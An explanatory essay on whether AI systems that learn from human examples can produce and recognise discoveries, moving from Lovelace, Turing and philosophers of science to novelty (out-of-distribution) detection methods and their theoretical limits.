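# Can a machine distinguish discovery from routine operation? Novelty detection and the limits of learning from human teaching

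## What separates a discovery from a routine result, and who has to recognise it?

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, programs acquire their abilities from examples or from trial and error, instead of following rules that a programmer has written out in full. Most of the examples come from people, including the games they played, the sentences they wrote and the proofs they published. Some of these programs now produce results that no one had published before. This raises the question of whether a system that learned from people can produce something they did not know, and the separate question of whether it can recognise that a result is new. A system can have either ability without the other. A search program can print a formula that no mathematician has seen without detecting that it is new, and a database can show that a formula is missing from its records without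 being able to invent one.

Doubts about whether a machine can produce a discovery are older than electronic computers. Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer, but never finished building it. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published an English translation of *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq* (1842), by the Italian engineer Menabrea, with long notes of her own. She wrote in the last note that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She thought it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, including follow an analysis, but could not anticipate a mathematical truth.

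People usually quote that remark without the neighbouring notes, which complicate it. Lovelace pointed out that the engine could solve a formula that nobody had ever worked out, as long as someone knew which operations to perform. She observed that earlier astronomers' calculations agreed exactly on only 101 of about 295 coefficients that describe irregularities in the Moon's motion, and that the engine would remove the errors of calculation. She also imagined making up laws for series at random and having the engine deduce numbers that no one would otherwise have thought of obtaining, though she expected little from this beyond philosophical amusement. So Lovelace allowed that the engine could print something unknown, but she gave it no credit for the result because a person had chosen the operations.

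Alan Turing (1950), one of the founders of computer science, answered Ada Lovelace in the paper that introduced the Turing test. He agreed that she had no evidence of machines that think for themselves, but added that this was not evidence against them. He also considered a blunter form of her objection, that a machine can never do anything really new, and asked who could be certain that his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". If a result cannot count as a discovery because it grew out of teaching, then most of human mathematics doesn't count either.

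Turing preferred to argue about surprise, since he could report on that directly. Machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked out what to expect in a hurry. He expected the objection that the surprise was a creative act of his own and reflected no credit on the machine, and he replied that being surprised takes the same mental act whether the cause is a man, a book or a machine. This is a fair argument about credit, but the surprise is still entirely Turing's, and the argument gives no reason to think that the machine noticed anything. His better point is that it is a fallacy, one he thought especially common among philosophers and mathematicians, to assume that a mind which grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once. No mind does, so working out consequences can be very valuable.

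### Learning from examples and learning from outcomes

Turing proposed building a much simpler "child machine" and teaching it, instead of programming an adult mind. He noted that the teacher would often know little about what was going on inside the machine. That makes it odd to insist that the machine does only what its teacher knows how to order it to do.

Modern machine learning follows the proposal in outline. The examples make up the *training data*. A training procedure uses them to adjust the numbers inside a *model* (billions of them in a large system) until the model's behaviour fits the examples. For any input, the finished model computes a probability for each possible output, and together these form a probability distribution. Turing described a small case, in which a machine that has to state the value of π might answer 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 or 3.16 with probabilities 0.05,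 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, computes a distribution over the possible next words (strictly, fragments of words) given the text so far. The program picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Almost any string of words has some chance of being produced, so a language model constantly produces sentences that are not in its training data.

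There are two main ways to shape those probabilities. *Imitation learning* trains a system to reproduce the choices in human examples. A chess program might be trained on positions paired with strong players' moves, which makes it more likely to play those moves, including the blunders. *Reinforcement learning* rewards or penalises what the system tries, without showing it the right answer, and makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Turing described this method too, and recognised that if a teacher communicates only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed their number. A child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. He therefore also wanted to give the pupil instructions in a language. Developers of current language models similarly combine two methods, training the models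 first to imitate text and then through reinforcement.

Reinforcement needs a way to decide which results to reward. A *verifier* is whatever determines if a candidate result is correct, such as a game score, an experiment, or a proof checker (a program that tests every step of a formally written proof). Turing's paper gives the toy problem of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A machine can work upwards from 51 or pick numbers at random, and either way each candidate is quick to check. The number 81 passes because 8 + 1 = 9 and 9 × 9 = 81. It would also pass if the machine had copied it from a puzzle book, because this kind of verifier checks only whether an answer is correct, not whether someone had already found it.

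### New to the model, to the teachers, to the record

The British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden supplied the standard terms for distinguishing ideas that are new to one person from ideas that are new to everyone. In *Precis of The creative mind* (1994), an idea is psychologically creative if the person who has it could not have had it before, even if others already had. It is historically creative if, in addition, nobody else in human history has had it before. Boden requires the idea to be valuable in both cases. *Creativity and artificial intelligence* (1998) applies the psychological notion to AI systems as well as people.

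When a machine learns from people, even newness alone has to be judged against three reference points. A result is *new to the model* if it is absent from the training data and from anything the system has met since. It is *new to the teachers* if the people who supplied the examples neither did it nor knew it. It is *new to the record* if nobody has published it or otherwise known it. Boden's psychological sense of newness corresponds to the first and her historical sense to the third. She has no separate term for newness to the teachers, but an example in her *Creativity in a Nutshell* shows why it matters. A girl of twelve who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Boden would call this truly imaginative, unless an adult had been talking around the subject with her and had mentioned some of the key ideas.

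The three are easier to separate in a geometry lesson. A pupil knows that the line joining the midpoints of two sides of a triangle is parallel to the third side and half as long. While doodling, she joins the midpoints of the sides of an irregular quadrilateral, and the result looks like a parallelogram. She draws a diagonal, which cuts the quadrilateral into two triangles, and applies the rule to each. Two opposite sides of the inner figure are each parallel to the diagonal and half its length, so the inner figure must be a parallelogram. This is Varignon's theorem, published in 1731.

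| Circumstances | New to the pupil? | New to the teacher? | New to the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher knows the theorem but never taught it | Yes | No | No |
| The teacher has never heard of it | Yes | Yes | No |
| The pupil once saw it in a book and has forgotten; the teacher has never heard of it | No | Yes | No |
| The same lesson, had it taken place before anyone knew the theorem | Yes | Yes | Yes |

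The proof is identical in every row. When the theorem is new to the pupil but already in the record, she has made a *rediscovery*. The case is awkward if she read the theorem in a book and forgot it, because she would sincerely report having found it herself. A language model trained on a large part of the public internet is in a comparable position, and its developers may not be able to list what its training data contained.

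Examining the pupil's thinking or her proof can't settle the last column; someone has to check the historical record. Even then the verdict is provisional. Boden remarks that we are often mistaken about historical creativity, since historians keep finding people who had famous ideas earlier, and the surviving evidence depends on floods, fashions, rivalries and wars. Even a machine that could inspect its own workings perfectly would have to consult this incomplete record.

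The pupil's theorem could be a discovery or a *routine result*, one that she got by recalling or directly applying what she had learned. Boden sets a strict standard for radical originality, which is that the existing rules could not have generated the idea. She gives the example of a sentence about deckchairs on a mountain top, three miles from some artificial flowers. Probably nobody had written it before her, but it is nothing special because the ordinary rules of English generate it. The pupil's theorem fails this standard, but so does nearly every theorem that follows from accepted axioms, so the standard is not much help in sorting mathematical results. Boden also recognises a humbler achievement, exploring a style of thought to find what it already allowed, and Turing's remark about consequences explains why that is worth doing. The pupil, for instance, drew the diagonal without being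 told to. The distance between what a learner was taught and what she had to find is a matter of degree, and Boden recommends asking how creative an idea is, and in what way, rather than whether it is creative.

### Correctness and interest

A result can be new to everybody and still be worthless, most simply because it is false. Turing imagined a machine that does nothing but type "0 = 1", and he expected any machine that generalises from experience to reach some false conclusions. Errors are likely to be missing from the published record, because people seldom publish statements they know to be wrong. A system that reported every unfamiliar output as a discovery could easily produce mostly mistakes.

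A result can also be new, correct and dull. The product of two random hundred-digit numbers is almost certainly one that nobody has written down. Lovelace's made-up series are another example. *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, argues that anyone can chain a few known facts into a correct new one, but finding a result that matters is hard, and researchers judge what matters partly by taste and fashion. The commentary also doubted that an indisputable AI breakthrough would come soon. AI proofs of long-open mathematical problems have since overtaken that forecast, but the distinction between results that are merely new and results that matter still holds. In *AI cannot automate science* (2026), the philosopher Alessandra Buccella complained that AI systems for science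 lack common sense and so can recommend unrealistic or irrelevant experiments. An irrelevant experiment may well be one that nobody has run, so her complaint is about interest rather than novelty.

Interest is harder to automate than correctness because somebody has to state the standard. Boden describes programs that evolve pictures by making random changes to their own rules. Making the changes was easy, but nobody could write down what makes a picture good, so a person picked the winners in each generation. Engineers could state the criterion for a program that locates leaks in oil pipelines, so that program applied it unaided. In science the standard also shifts, because whether a finding is interesting depends on the other theories current at the time. Researchers have proposed formal measures of interestingness, but these still have to match what some community cares about.

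### Does a discoverer have to recognise the discovery?

In one of four questions she named after Lovelace, Boden asked whether a computer could ever appear to recognise creativity, and she gave a guarded yes. Selmer Bringsjord thought the answer was obviously yes, although he rejected her view that computational ideas help to explain human creativity. Neither answer settles whether discovering something requires recognising it, and philosophers of science disagree about that.

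Duede and Friedman (2025), in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, give the name "cognitivists" to those who think discovery requires certain mental capacities in the discoverer. Their main opponent is Bergamaschi Ganapini (2025), in *Can AI Make Scientific Discoveries?*, who argues that current AI systems do not qualify. Set out in steps, the cognitivist argument is this:

1. A discovery is an achievement in knowledge, so stumbling on something important is not enough.
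2. An achievement of this kind has to express the finder's competence in the field. Either the finder reasoned as people in that field reason, or the finder can explain why the finding matters.
3. The finder also needs some insight into that competence, including where it gives out.
4. Current AI systems lack this competence and this insight, or at any rate nobody can show that they have them.
5. Therefore current AI systems do not make scientific discoveries, however useful their output.

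Two cases make the opening steps appealing. In 1974 farmers digging a well near Xi'an struck fragments of the Terracotta Army, and most people would not say the farmers made a scientific discovery. In 2004, after years of searching in the Canadian Arctic, Neil Shubin, Edward Daeschler and Farish Jenkins dug up *Tiktaalik*, a fossil intermediate between fish and land animals. They had worked out where such a fossil should lie and what it should look like, and people credit them with discovering it.

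The fourth step is the least secure. Cognitivists support it by citing the opacity of trained models. A language model will generate reasons for an answer, but nobody can tell from the text whether those reasons produced the answer. Duede and Friedman point out that opacity justifies at most suspending judgment, and that it turns a philosophical thesis into an empirical question about particular systems. Scientists often can't see how they reached their own ideas either; August Kekulé is said to have found the ring structure of benzene in a dream.

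Their main objection, however, is to the second and third steps, and it rests on one case. In late 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, then a second-year doctoral student, was monitoring the chart recorder of a new radio telescope when she noticed what she called "scruff", bursts that recurred at fixed intervals from a single patch of sky. She could not explain them, say whether they fitted any model in astrophysics, or rule out interference or a mistake of her own. But she could see that they differed from the rest of the trace, and she kept collecting data. Her supervisor Antony Hewish and others then established that the source was a new kind of object, a pulsar. Almost nobody doubts that Bell Burnell discovered it, so Duede and Friedman conclude that competence and self-insight cannot be necessary for discovery.

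The case does not fully support that conclusion. A cognitivist can answer that noticing a faint irregularity in a long paper trace, and persisting with it, is the competence the job required, and that someone without training would have missed it. The case does show that recognition has parts. Bell Burnell recognised that the signal was unlike what she had seen before, but not yet that it was new to astronomy or why it mattered, which other people helped to establish. If she counts as the discoverer, a discoverer needs at most the first kind of recognition.

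Duede and Friedman go further and do not require awareness of any kind. They define a discoverer as anyone or anything whose work reveals or bridges a gap in knowledge. The pulsar revealed a gap between what astronomers expected and what was there, and *Tiktaalik* filled a gap that palaeontologists had already identified. Their main machine example is the work on a packing problem by FunSearch, a system that Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024.

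The problem is to pack items of various sizes into as few equal bins as possible when the items arrive one at a time and the later ones are unknown. A standard rule, "best fit", puts each item into the bin where it leaves the least room, which tends to leave gaps too small for anything else. FunSearch used a language model, further trained on computer code, to write small functions that rate the bins. A separate evaluator ran every function on a sample sequence of items, rejected any packing that overfilled a bin, and scored the rest by the number of bins used. The system stored the best functions in a database and gave some of them back to the language model to improve. After roughly a million rounds, it had a rule that nobody had considered before. The rule first rates every bin that has room for the item. It then takes the bin that best fit would choose, multiplies that bin's rating by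 the size of the item, and subtracts the fourth power of the space that would remain. The item goes into the bin that now has the highest rating. This packs the bins tightly, but not so tightly that it creates useless gaps.

Researchers knew that better rules must exist but did not know what they were, so Duede and Friedman credit the system with filling that gap in knowledge. The language model wrote the rule and the evaluator gave it a high score, but only people compared it with the published literature and decided that a better packing rule was worth having.

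The gap account also has weak points. The farmers dug up something that scholarship could not yet accommodate. Duede and Friedman exclude them because an accident is not a success, but success normally presupposes an aim, and it is not obvious that FunSearch had one apart from the score its designers wrote. They exclude pocket calculators because a calculator only speeds up work people could in principle do already, but one could say the same of a search through a million short programs. They reply that the human researchers could not have reached the result alone, which is plausible, but it makes discovery depend on how hard people would have found the task.

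Duede and Friedman are more sympathetic to another objection, that a discoverer may need standing in a scientific community, where others can rely on and question their word. They grant that today's AI systems mostly lack such standing, but regard this as a historical accident that science may soon correct. They also do not want to give machines prizes or call them scientists. *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (2026), a philosophy preprint, leaves open whether machine-learning systems already perform part of a researcher's role.

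Duede and Friedman argue that a discoverer need not be able to explain why a finding matters, but they see value in this ability. A scientist who has it saves others the work of figuring out the finding's importance and helps a field decide where to direct money and attention. If machines produce findings without this ability, some other part of the scientific system has to identify which ones matter. The discoverer may not need to recognise the discovery, but someone does, because otherwise it stays in a database with nothing to distinguish it from other output.

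### Can a result be newer than the concepts behind it?

Even if a machine can make discoveries, people chose its data and categories, which may limit how new those discoveries can be. In *Strong Novelty Regained*, Champion reconstructs this worry from the philosophers Emanuele Ratti and Florian Boge, then argues against it.

Ratti, writing about molecular biology in 2020, ranked novelty by what it changes. The weakest sort adds another model to a family that biologists already use. A stronger sort forces them to modify the family. The strongest changes the concepts they use to describe phenomena, and Ratti held that machine learning cannot do this. His reason was that biologists need existing concepts both to label the training examples with the right answers in supervised learning and to interpret the groups into which a program sorts unlabelled data in unsupervised learning. Boge, in 2022,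 allowed that neural networks might prompt a radical change of concepts, but thought it unlikely unless the right geniuses were there to see what a network's output meant. Champion condenses the shared reasoning into two premises. The first is that strong novelty is change in how scientists conceptualise phenomena. The second is that a model whose design uses prior concepts of a phenomenon will neither generate nor stimulate significant change in those concepts.

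Champion's reply to the second premise is that a label can identify a thing without explaining it. In 2018, Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained a neural network to predict where aftershocks follow an earthquake. The labels were entirely conventional and recorded only whether a given place had an aftershock. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1, the network scored 0.849 and the existing theoretical model 0.583. Seismologists learned from this that their theory was missing something large, and by studying the network's predictions they identified three physical quantities that account for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Ratti could place the case in his middle category, because the concept of an aftershock did not change. Even so, a model trained on conventional labels had exposed how little the existing theory explained.

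Champion also rejects the first premise, because science can change without acquiring new concepts. A result may overturn a confident expectation, narrow the uncertainty about whether an idea is worth pursuing, as the aftershock network did, or raise a possibility no one had considered. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) trained a model on more than fifty thousand arrests in one North Carolina county to predict which defendants judges would detain before trial, partly from their photographs. They then generated pairs of artificial faces that differed mainly in the predicted risk of detention, and asked non-experts to describe the difference. The non-experts said "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced", features associated with release that earlier research had not identified. The model's predictions lost little of their power when the researchers controlled for every visual trait already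 known to matter, so the model had found a new signal, though it took human volunteers to put it into words.

The case that most weakens the argument from prior concepts involves no training data. In 2017 Mario Krenn and colleagues reported an experiment that a search program had designed from standard optical parts such as crystals, beam splitters and prisms. They wanted to entangle several photons, linking their properties in a way only quantum physics allows, across as many dimensions as possible. With two crystals, each thought to contribute three dimensions, they expected at most 3 × 3 = 9, but the program returned a design that gave ten. When the physicists analysed the design, they found an additional event in which both crystals fire together. From this they developed a new concept, entanglement by path identity, and applied it to other experiments.

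People supplied every component and rule in that search, yet it still led to a new concept. So a design built on old concepts can *stimulate* conceptual change. The case doesn't show that such a design can *generate* it, because it was the physicists who were surprised, investigated, and named what they found. Champion thinks it plausible that deep neural networks form their own categories, some perhaps unlike any humans use, but concedes that the available methods for reading those categories still rely on a person to say what they are.

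## Can a learning system detect that an input is unlike its training data?

Bell Burnell's discovery of the pulsar began when she noticed that a few marks on a chart were unlike the rest. *Novelty detection*, often called out-of-distribution detection, aims to enable a machine to notice such differences. A detector scores how much each input differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. At best, the alarm means that the input is new to the model, because the detector has no access to what the teachers knew or to the published record.

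Most of this work has a practical motive. For example, a program that diagnoses scans should decline to classify one from a type of scanner absent from its training data. Some researchers also use novelty scores to reward programs for exploring. An input can differ from the training data in two ways. In a *covariate shift*, familiar things appear in an unfamiliar form, such as a cartoon of a cat when the program was trained on photographs. In a *semantic shift*, the input shows a new kind of thing, such as an airplane when the program was trained only on cats and dogs. Discoveries are more like semantic shifts, which are often harder to detect than covariate shifts.

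### Five ways to score unfamiliarity

Suppose a program has learned to label photographs as cats or dogs, and someone gives it a photograph of an airplane.

One kind of detector estimates how probable the photograph is. It uses a *generative model*, which learns to produce data resembling its training examples. Many such models can also compute an input's *probability density*, usually called its likelihood, which measures how concentrated the model's probability is around that input. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed flagging inputs whose density is low. A model trained on cat and dog photographs should assign the airplane a low density.

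Distance methods compare the input with stored examples. Raw pixels work poorly for this, because shifting a picture slightly changes nearly all of them. Detectors therefore tend to compare *features*, the list of numbers that a trained classifier computes just before it picks a label. The simplest version finds the stored examples with the closest features and measures how far away they are. The *Mahalanobis distance* method summarises each class by its mean μ and its covariance Σ, a table of how the features vary together. For an input with features x, the squared distance to a class is (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ), and the detector uses the smallest value over the classes as its score. The covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions in which the examples hardly vary. If the standard deviation is 10 in one direction and 1 in another, being 5 units from the mean adds 0.25 to the squared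 distance in the first direction and 25 in the second.

A reconstruction detector uses a network that compresses each input into a much shorter code and then rebuilds the input from that code. A network trained on pictures of cats and dogs gets good at rebuilding fur and ears, so it should rebuild an airplane poorly. The detector scores novelty by the difference between the original picture and the rebuilt one. It can miss very simple inputs, because a network that can rebuild fur may also rebuild a blank wall accurately.

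The score that takes the least computation needs no extra model. A classifier computes a probability for each label, and the detector uses the largest one as a measure of confidence. It treats an input classified as "cat" with probability 0.99 as familiar, but flags one with probability 0.55 as possibly unlike the training data.

The last method is to train several models on the same data from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. If two models both output "cat 0.5, dog 0.5", their outputs match, which indicates an ambiguous picture. If one gives cat a probability of 1 and the other gives dog a probability of 1, the average is again 0.5 and 0.5, but the models disagree. The usual score is the uncertainty of the averaged output, in bits, minus the average uncertainty of the separate outputs. The score is 1 − 1 = 0 in the first case and 1 − 0 = 1 in the second.

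Every score needs a threshold, and a stricter one catches more novelties but raises more false alarms on ordinary inputs. Researchers commonly set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then count how many novel inputs also pass. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, did this for 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Scores based on the classifier's certainty let through more than 60% of novel images on average. If a detector of that quality examined 10,000 inputs, of which 100 were novel, it would raise 495 false alarms and catch at most 40 novelties, so more than nine alarms in ten would be false.

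Researchers use AUROC to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen novel input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

### High density does not mean familiarity

The density score has a flaw that is nearly invisible in one or two dimensions. Consider a distribution whose samples are lists of 1,000 independent numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The natural logarithm of the density at a point x is

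log p(x) = −(1000/2) log 2π − ‖x‖²/2

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre. The first term is the same everywhere, so the density is highest at the centre, where the second term vanishes.

Each squared number in a sample averages 1, so the squared distance from the centre averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of only about 45. A typical sample therefore lies about √1000 ≈ 31.6 from the centre, and more than 99.9% of samples lie between 29 and 34. At the typical distance, the log density is about 500 lower than at the centre, so the centre is roughly 10²¹⁷ times as dense. Yet the chance that a sample falls within half that distance of the centre is below 1 in 10¹³⁸.

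This is because probability is density multiplied by volume. Halving the radius of a ball in 1,000 dimensions divides its volume by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and the extra density near the centre is far too small to compensate. Something similar happens with sequences of symbols. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, which is about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads. But sequences with about 600 heads are so numerous that nobody will ever see the all-heads sequence.

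An input at the centre would therefore be extraordinary, but a density detector would rank it as the most familiar of all. The obvious fix is to check whether an input's log density is close to the average for samples, rather than high. Information theorists call the inputs that pass this test the *typical set*. In the example, the test computes ½|1000 − ‖x‖²|, which is usually below 50 for a real sample and is 500 for the centre. The test still misses some unusual inputs. A list of 1,000 ones lies exactly √1000 from the centre and so scores 0, although no random sample would look like that.

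### The house-number result and its explanations

Image models have the same problem. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow, a generative model that computes exact densities, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Glow gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 photographs, including those it had trained on. In bits per dimension, where lower means more likely, unseen CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 and house numbers 2.39. Each picture consists of 3,072 values, one per dimension, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per picture.

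The same thing happened with other pairs of datasets. A model of clothing pictures (Fashion-MNIST) gave higher likelihood to handwritten digits (MNIST), and a model of celebrity faces (CelebA) gave higher likelihood to house numbers. The effect ran in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. Two other types of generative model also failed, and averaging five copies of Glow made no difference. Pictures of one uniform colour had the highest likelihood of all.

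Nalisnick and colleagues explained that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two datasets have nearly the same average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around that average, so they lie closer to the peak of the density. Fading photographs towards grey raised their likelihood, as this explanation predicts. However, the derivation covers only a restricted version of Glow.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) added the argument about typical sets. A model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything that looks like a house number, just as samples from a high-dimensional bell curve almost never fall near its centre. The paper's test compares a batch's average log density with that of the training data, and sets the threshold by repeatedly resampling images of the same kind that were kept out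 of training. The test caught several of the earlier failures, but its success on the same pair of datasets varied drastically with the type of model. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) concluded that nobody had yet made typicality work for single inputs from general distributions. *SCOPED* (2025) has since used the idea to test single inputs with diffusion models, the kind behind many image generators.

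Some researchers looked for the cause in the model's assumptions or in the geometry of the data. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2019) attributes the problem to the single bell curve that such models usually start from, and reports that using a mixture of several lowered the likelihood of novel images. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) shows that where data cluster around a surface with few dimensions, density can be enormous even though the total probability is tiny. Its method improved detection by combining the likelihood with an estimate of that local dimension.

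Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the trouble would remain even if the model were perfect, because density depends on how the data are described. If a machine cuts squares with sides from 0 to 1 metre, all lengths being equally likely, every square has density 1 when measured by side. When the same squares are measured by area a, the density is 1/(2√a), so a square with a 10-centimetre side has density 5 and the largest has density 0.5. The 10-centimetre square now looks ten times as "normal" as the largest. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under weak conditions, some reversible change of description makes the density of continuous data completely flat, so that neither a density threshold nor the typicality test can pick out anything.

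They conclude that a detector needs explicit assumptions about which differences matter. Choosing to describe a picture by its pixels is already such an assumption, so most of their point holds even if pixels are a sensible choice and a detector need not work for every contrived alternative.

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) builds in an assumption of this kind. The method stores familiar examples and adds more noise to inputs that resemble them less, which restores the expected ranking. It still worked when the model received meaningless noise instead of the picture, which suggests that its success comes mostly from the comparison with stored examples.

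### What familiar examples alone can teach

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves limits that apply to any score. In its setting, a detector trains on n familiar examples. It then receives a mixture of familiar and novel inputs, in unknown proportions, and has to flag the novel ones and label the rest. The designer has a set of classifiers to choose from. The designer also knows which pairs of distributions are possible, one for familiar inputs and one for novel inputs, but not which pair is the real one. Detection is *learnable* if a single training method's error approaches that of the best available classifier as n grows, for every possible pair and at a guaranteed rate.

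If every world is possible, detection is not learnable with any non-trivial set of classifiers. Two worlds can have the same familiar inputs but different novel ones. The training examples then look the same in both, so the method produces the same detector. If the two worlds need different detectors, it fails in at least one. The problem is worst where familiar and novel inputs overlap, because the best decision there depends on how common the novel inputs are, which can't be learned from the training examples.

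Forbidding overlap is not enough. Detection remains unlearnable under three conditions that many practical systems meet:

- the classifiers have limited flexibility (a finite *VC dimension*, which normally guarantees that learning succeeds);
- there is no limit on how many inputs a classifier may accept as familiar;
- for every input, at least one classifier would flag it.

Fang and colleagues also found conditions that restore learnability. When familiar and novel inputs do not overlap, a rich enough set of classifiers suffices if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet that condition, but there are 256³⁰⁷² possible pictures of the CIFAR-10 size, so the result has little practical use. A more useful result is that, with finitely many possible familiar distributions, detection is learnable if and only if a *compatibility condition* holds. For each familiar distribution,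 one classifier must be nearly the best available on the familiar inputs and also on every novel distribution that might accompany them. This means the designer must know enough about the possible novelties for a single rule to cover them all. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a universal detector, but that detecting images that differ clearly from the training set in content and style is feasible. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to AUROC and again found impossibility results.

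Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition by letting the necessary number of examples differ from world to world. Even under this definition, a lack of overlap between familiar and novel inputs does not guarantee that detection can be learned, which disproves a conjecture from the earlier work. Detection can be learned if every novel input lies farther than some known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept whatever lies within τ of a stored example and flag everything else. It never accepts a novel input, and as examples accumulate it comes to accept practically all familiar ones. This is the nearest-example method with a guarantee that depends on knowing τ. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because real data and the standard tests have similarly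 convenient properties.

### Do common detectors measure the right thing?

Li and colleagues object more specifically that many popular detectors reuse a classifier, which learns only what separates its own classes. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. It had never needed to tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped, and the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Confidence fails for another reason, because doubt about which label is right differs from doubt that any label fits. A photograph of two ImageNet objects is familiar but ambiguous, while a close-up of a striped texture belongs to none of the classes. Yet the classifiers were about as certain of their labels for stripes as for ordinary photographs.

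To measure how much a better score could improve novelty detection, researchers trained an "oracle", a simple classifier that learns from the features of both familiar and novel images. Real detectors have no novel images to learn from. Where even the oracle fails, the features no longer contain the difference between familiar and novel images, so no score based on them can detect it. On a hard test, the oracle's error was still above 5% with features from the largest model, which had been trained on internet-scale data. Real detectors did much worse than the oracle, largely because they could not identify the features that mattered. Keeping only the most informative features improved the Mahalanobis score's performance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but features chosen for one novel dataset made detection worse on others.

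Disagreement between models becomes a weaker sign of novelty as they train on more familiar data. Models disagree because limited data leave room for several solutions. More familiar data make them converge, so they also disagree less about novel inputs, even though those inputs are as novel as before.

For density models, Li and colleagues start from Bayes' rule. Whether an input is more likely novel than familiar depends on the ratio p(x | novel) / p(x | familiar), and a density model estimates only the denominator. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and novel values one centred on 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar data flags −2 as readily as 2, although novel values are almost never that low, and reaches an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, gives larger values lower probability and reaches 0.92, the best possible score.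 The ratio stays the same however the data are represented, so Le Lan and Dinh's objection does not apply to it, but using it requires an estimate of the numerator. For text, a broadly trained language model can provide a substitute. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a detector that compares a text's likelihood under such a model with its likelihood under a version further trained on the familiar material.

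*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (Bomatter and Gouk, 2026) is the best reply to Li and colleagues. It accepts their case against classifiers but disputes their pessimism about generative models. Bomatter and Gouk trained a classifier on labelled recordings of the brain's electrical activity, and a generative model without the labels. They then altered test recordings, for instance by swapping electrode channels or filtering out some frequencies. The classifier's confidence scores mostly failed to detect the alterations. The generative model's scores did considerably better, and improved as the alterations grew more severe, so a generative detector can work even without a guarantee that it will work in general. Both kinds of score helped to predict the classifier's mistakes, since some mistakes come from strange recordings and others from ordinary but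 difficult ones. But all the alterations were distortions of the signal, so the experiment did not test the harder case of detecting a new kind of brain activity.

Two other papers from 2026 give reasons to distrust published scores, whether good or bad. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) traced one detector's low AUROC of 0.326 to a mistake in the test. The test counted office memos as novel, but the model had trained on memos, so the detector was right to rate them as familiar. When Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Even in tests without this mistake, no detector that lacked labelled novel examples matched a classifier trained on them, which used the model's responses to distinguish novel from familiar inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00.

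This suggests showing detectors some examples of novelty. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, tested how much that helps. The usual procedure fits a detector on half of a novel dataset and scores it on the other half. Lee and Kang also fitted detectors on several novel datasets and scored them on another that was left out of the fitting. The table gives AUROC as a percentage.

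| What the detector fits | ImageNet, usual procedure | ImageNet, unseen dataset | CIFAR-100, usual procedure | CIFAR-100, unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| Weights for 13 summaries of the distances to known classes | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| A weight for every feature | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

On CIFAR-100 (photographs in a hundred classes), the most flexible detector in the table appeared to gain 14 points but actually lost 6, because it had mostly learned to recognise the particular collections its designers had chosen as examples of novelty. Adjusting a single constant on a designated dataset avoided this loss but improved detection little.

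### Unusual inputs and discoveries

Even a detector that flagged every input unlike its training data would be poor at detecting discoveries, because damaged data are among the most unusual inputs. A photograph with half its pixels scrambled should get a very high novelty score, but it shows only that something went wrong with the file. A good detector would have flagged the pulsar signal that Bell Burnell called "scruff", but it would also have flagged interference from a faulty machine near the telescope.

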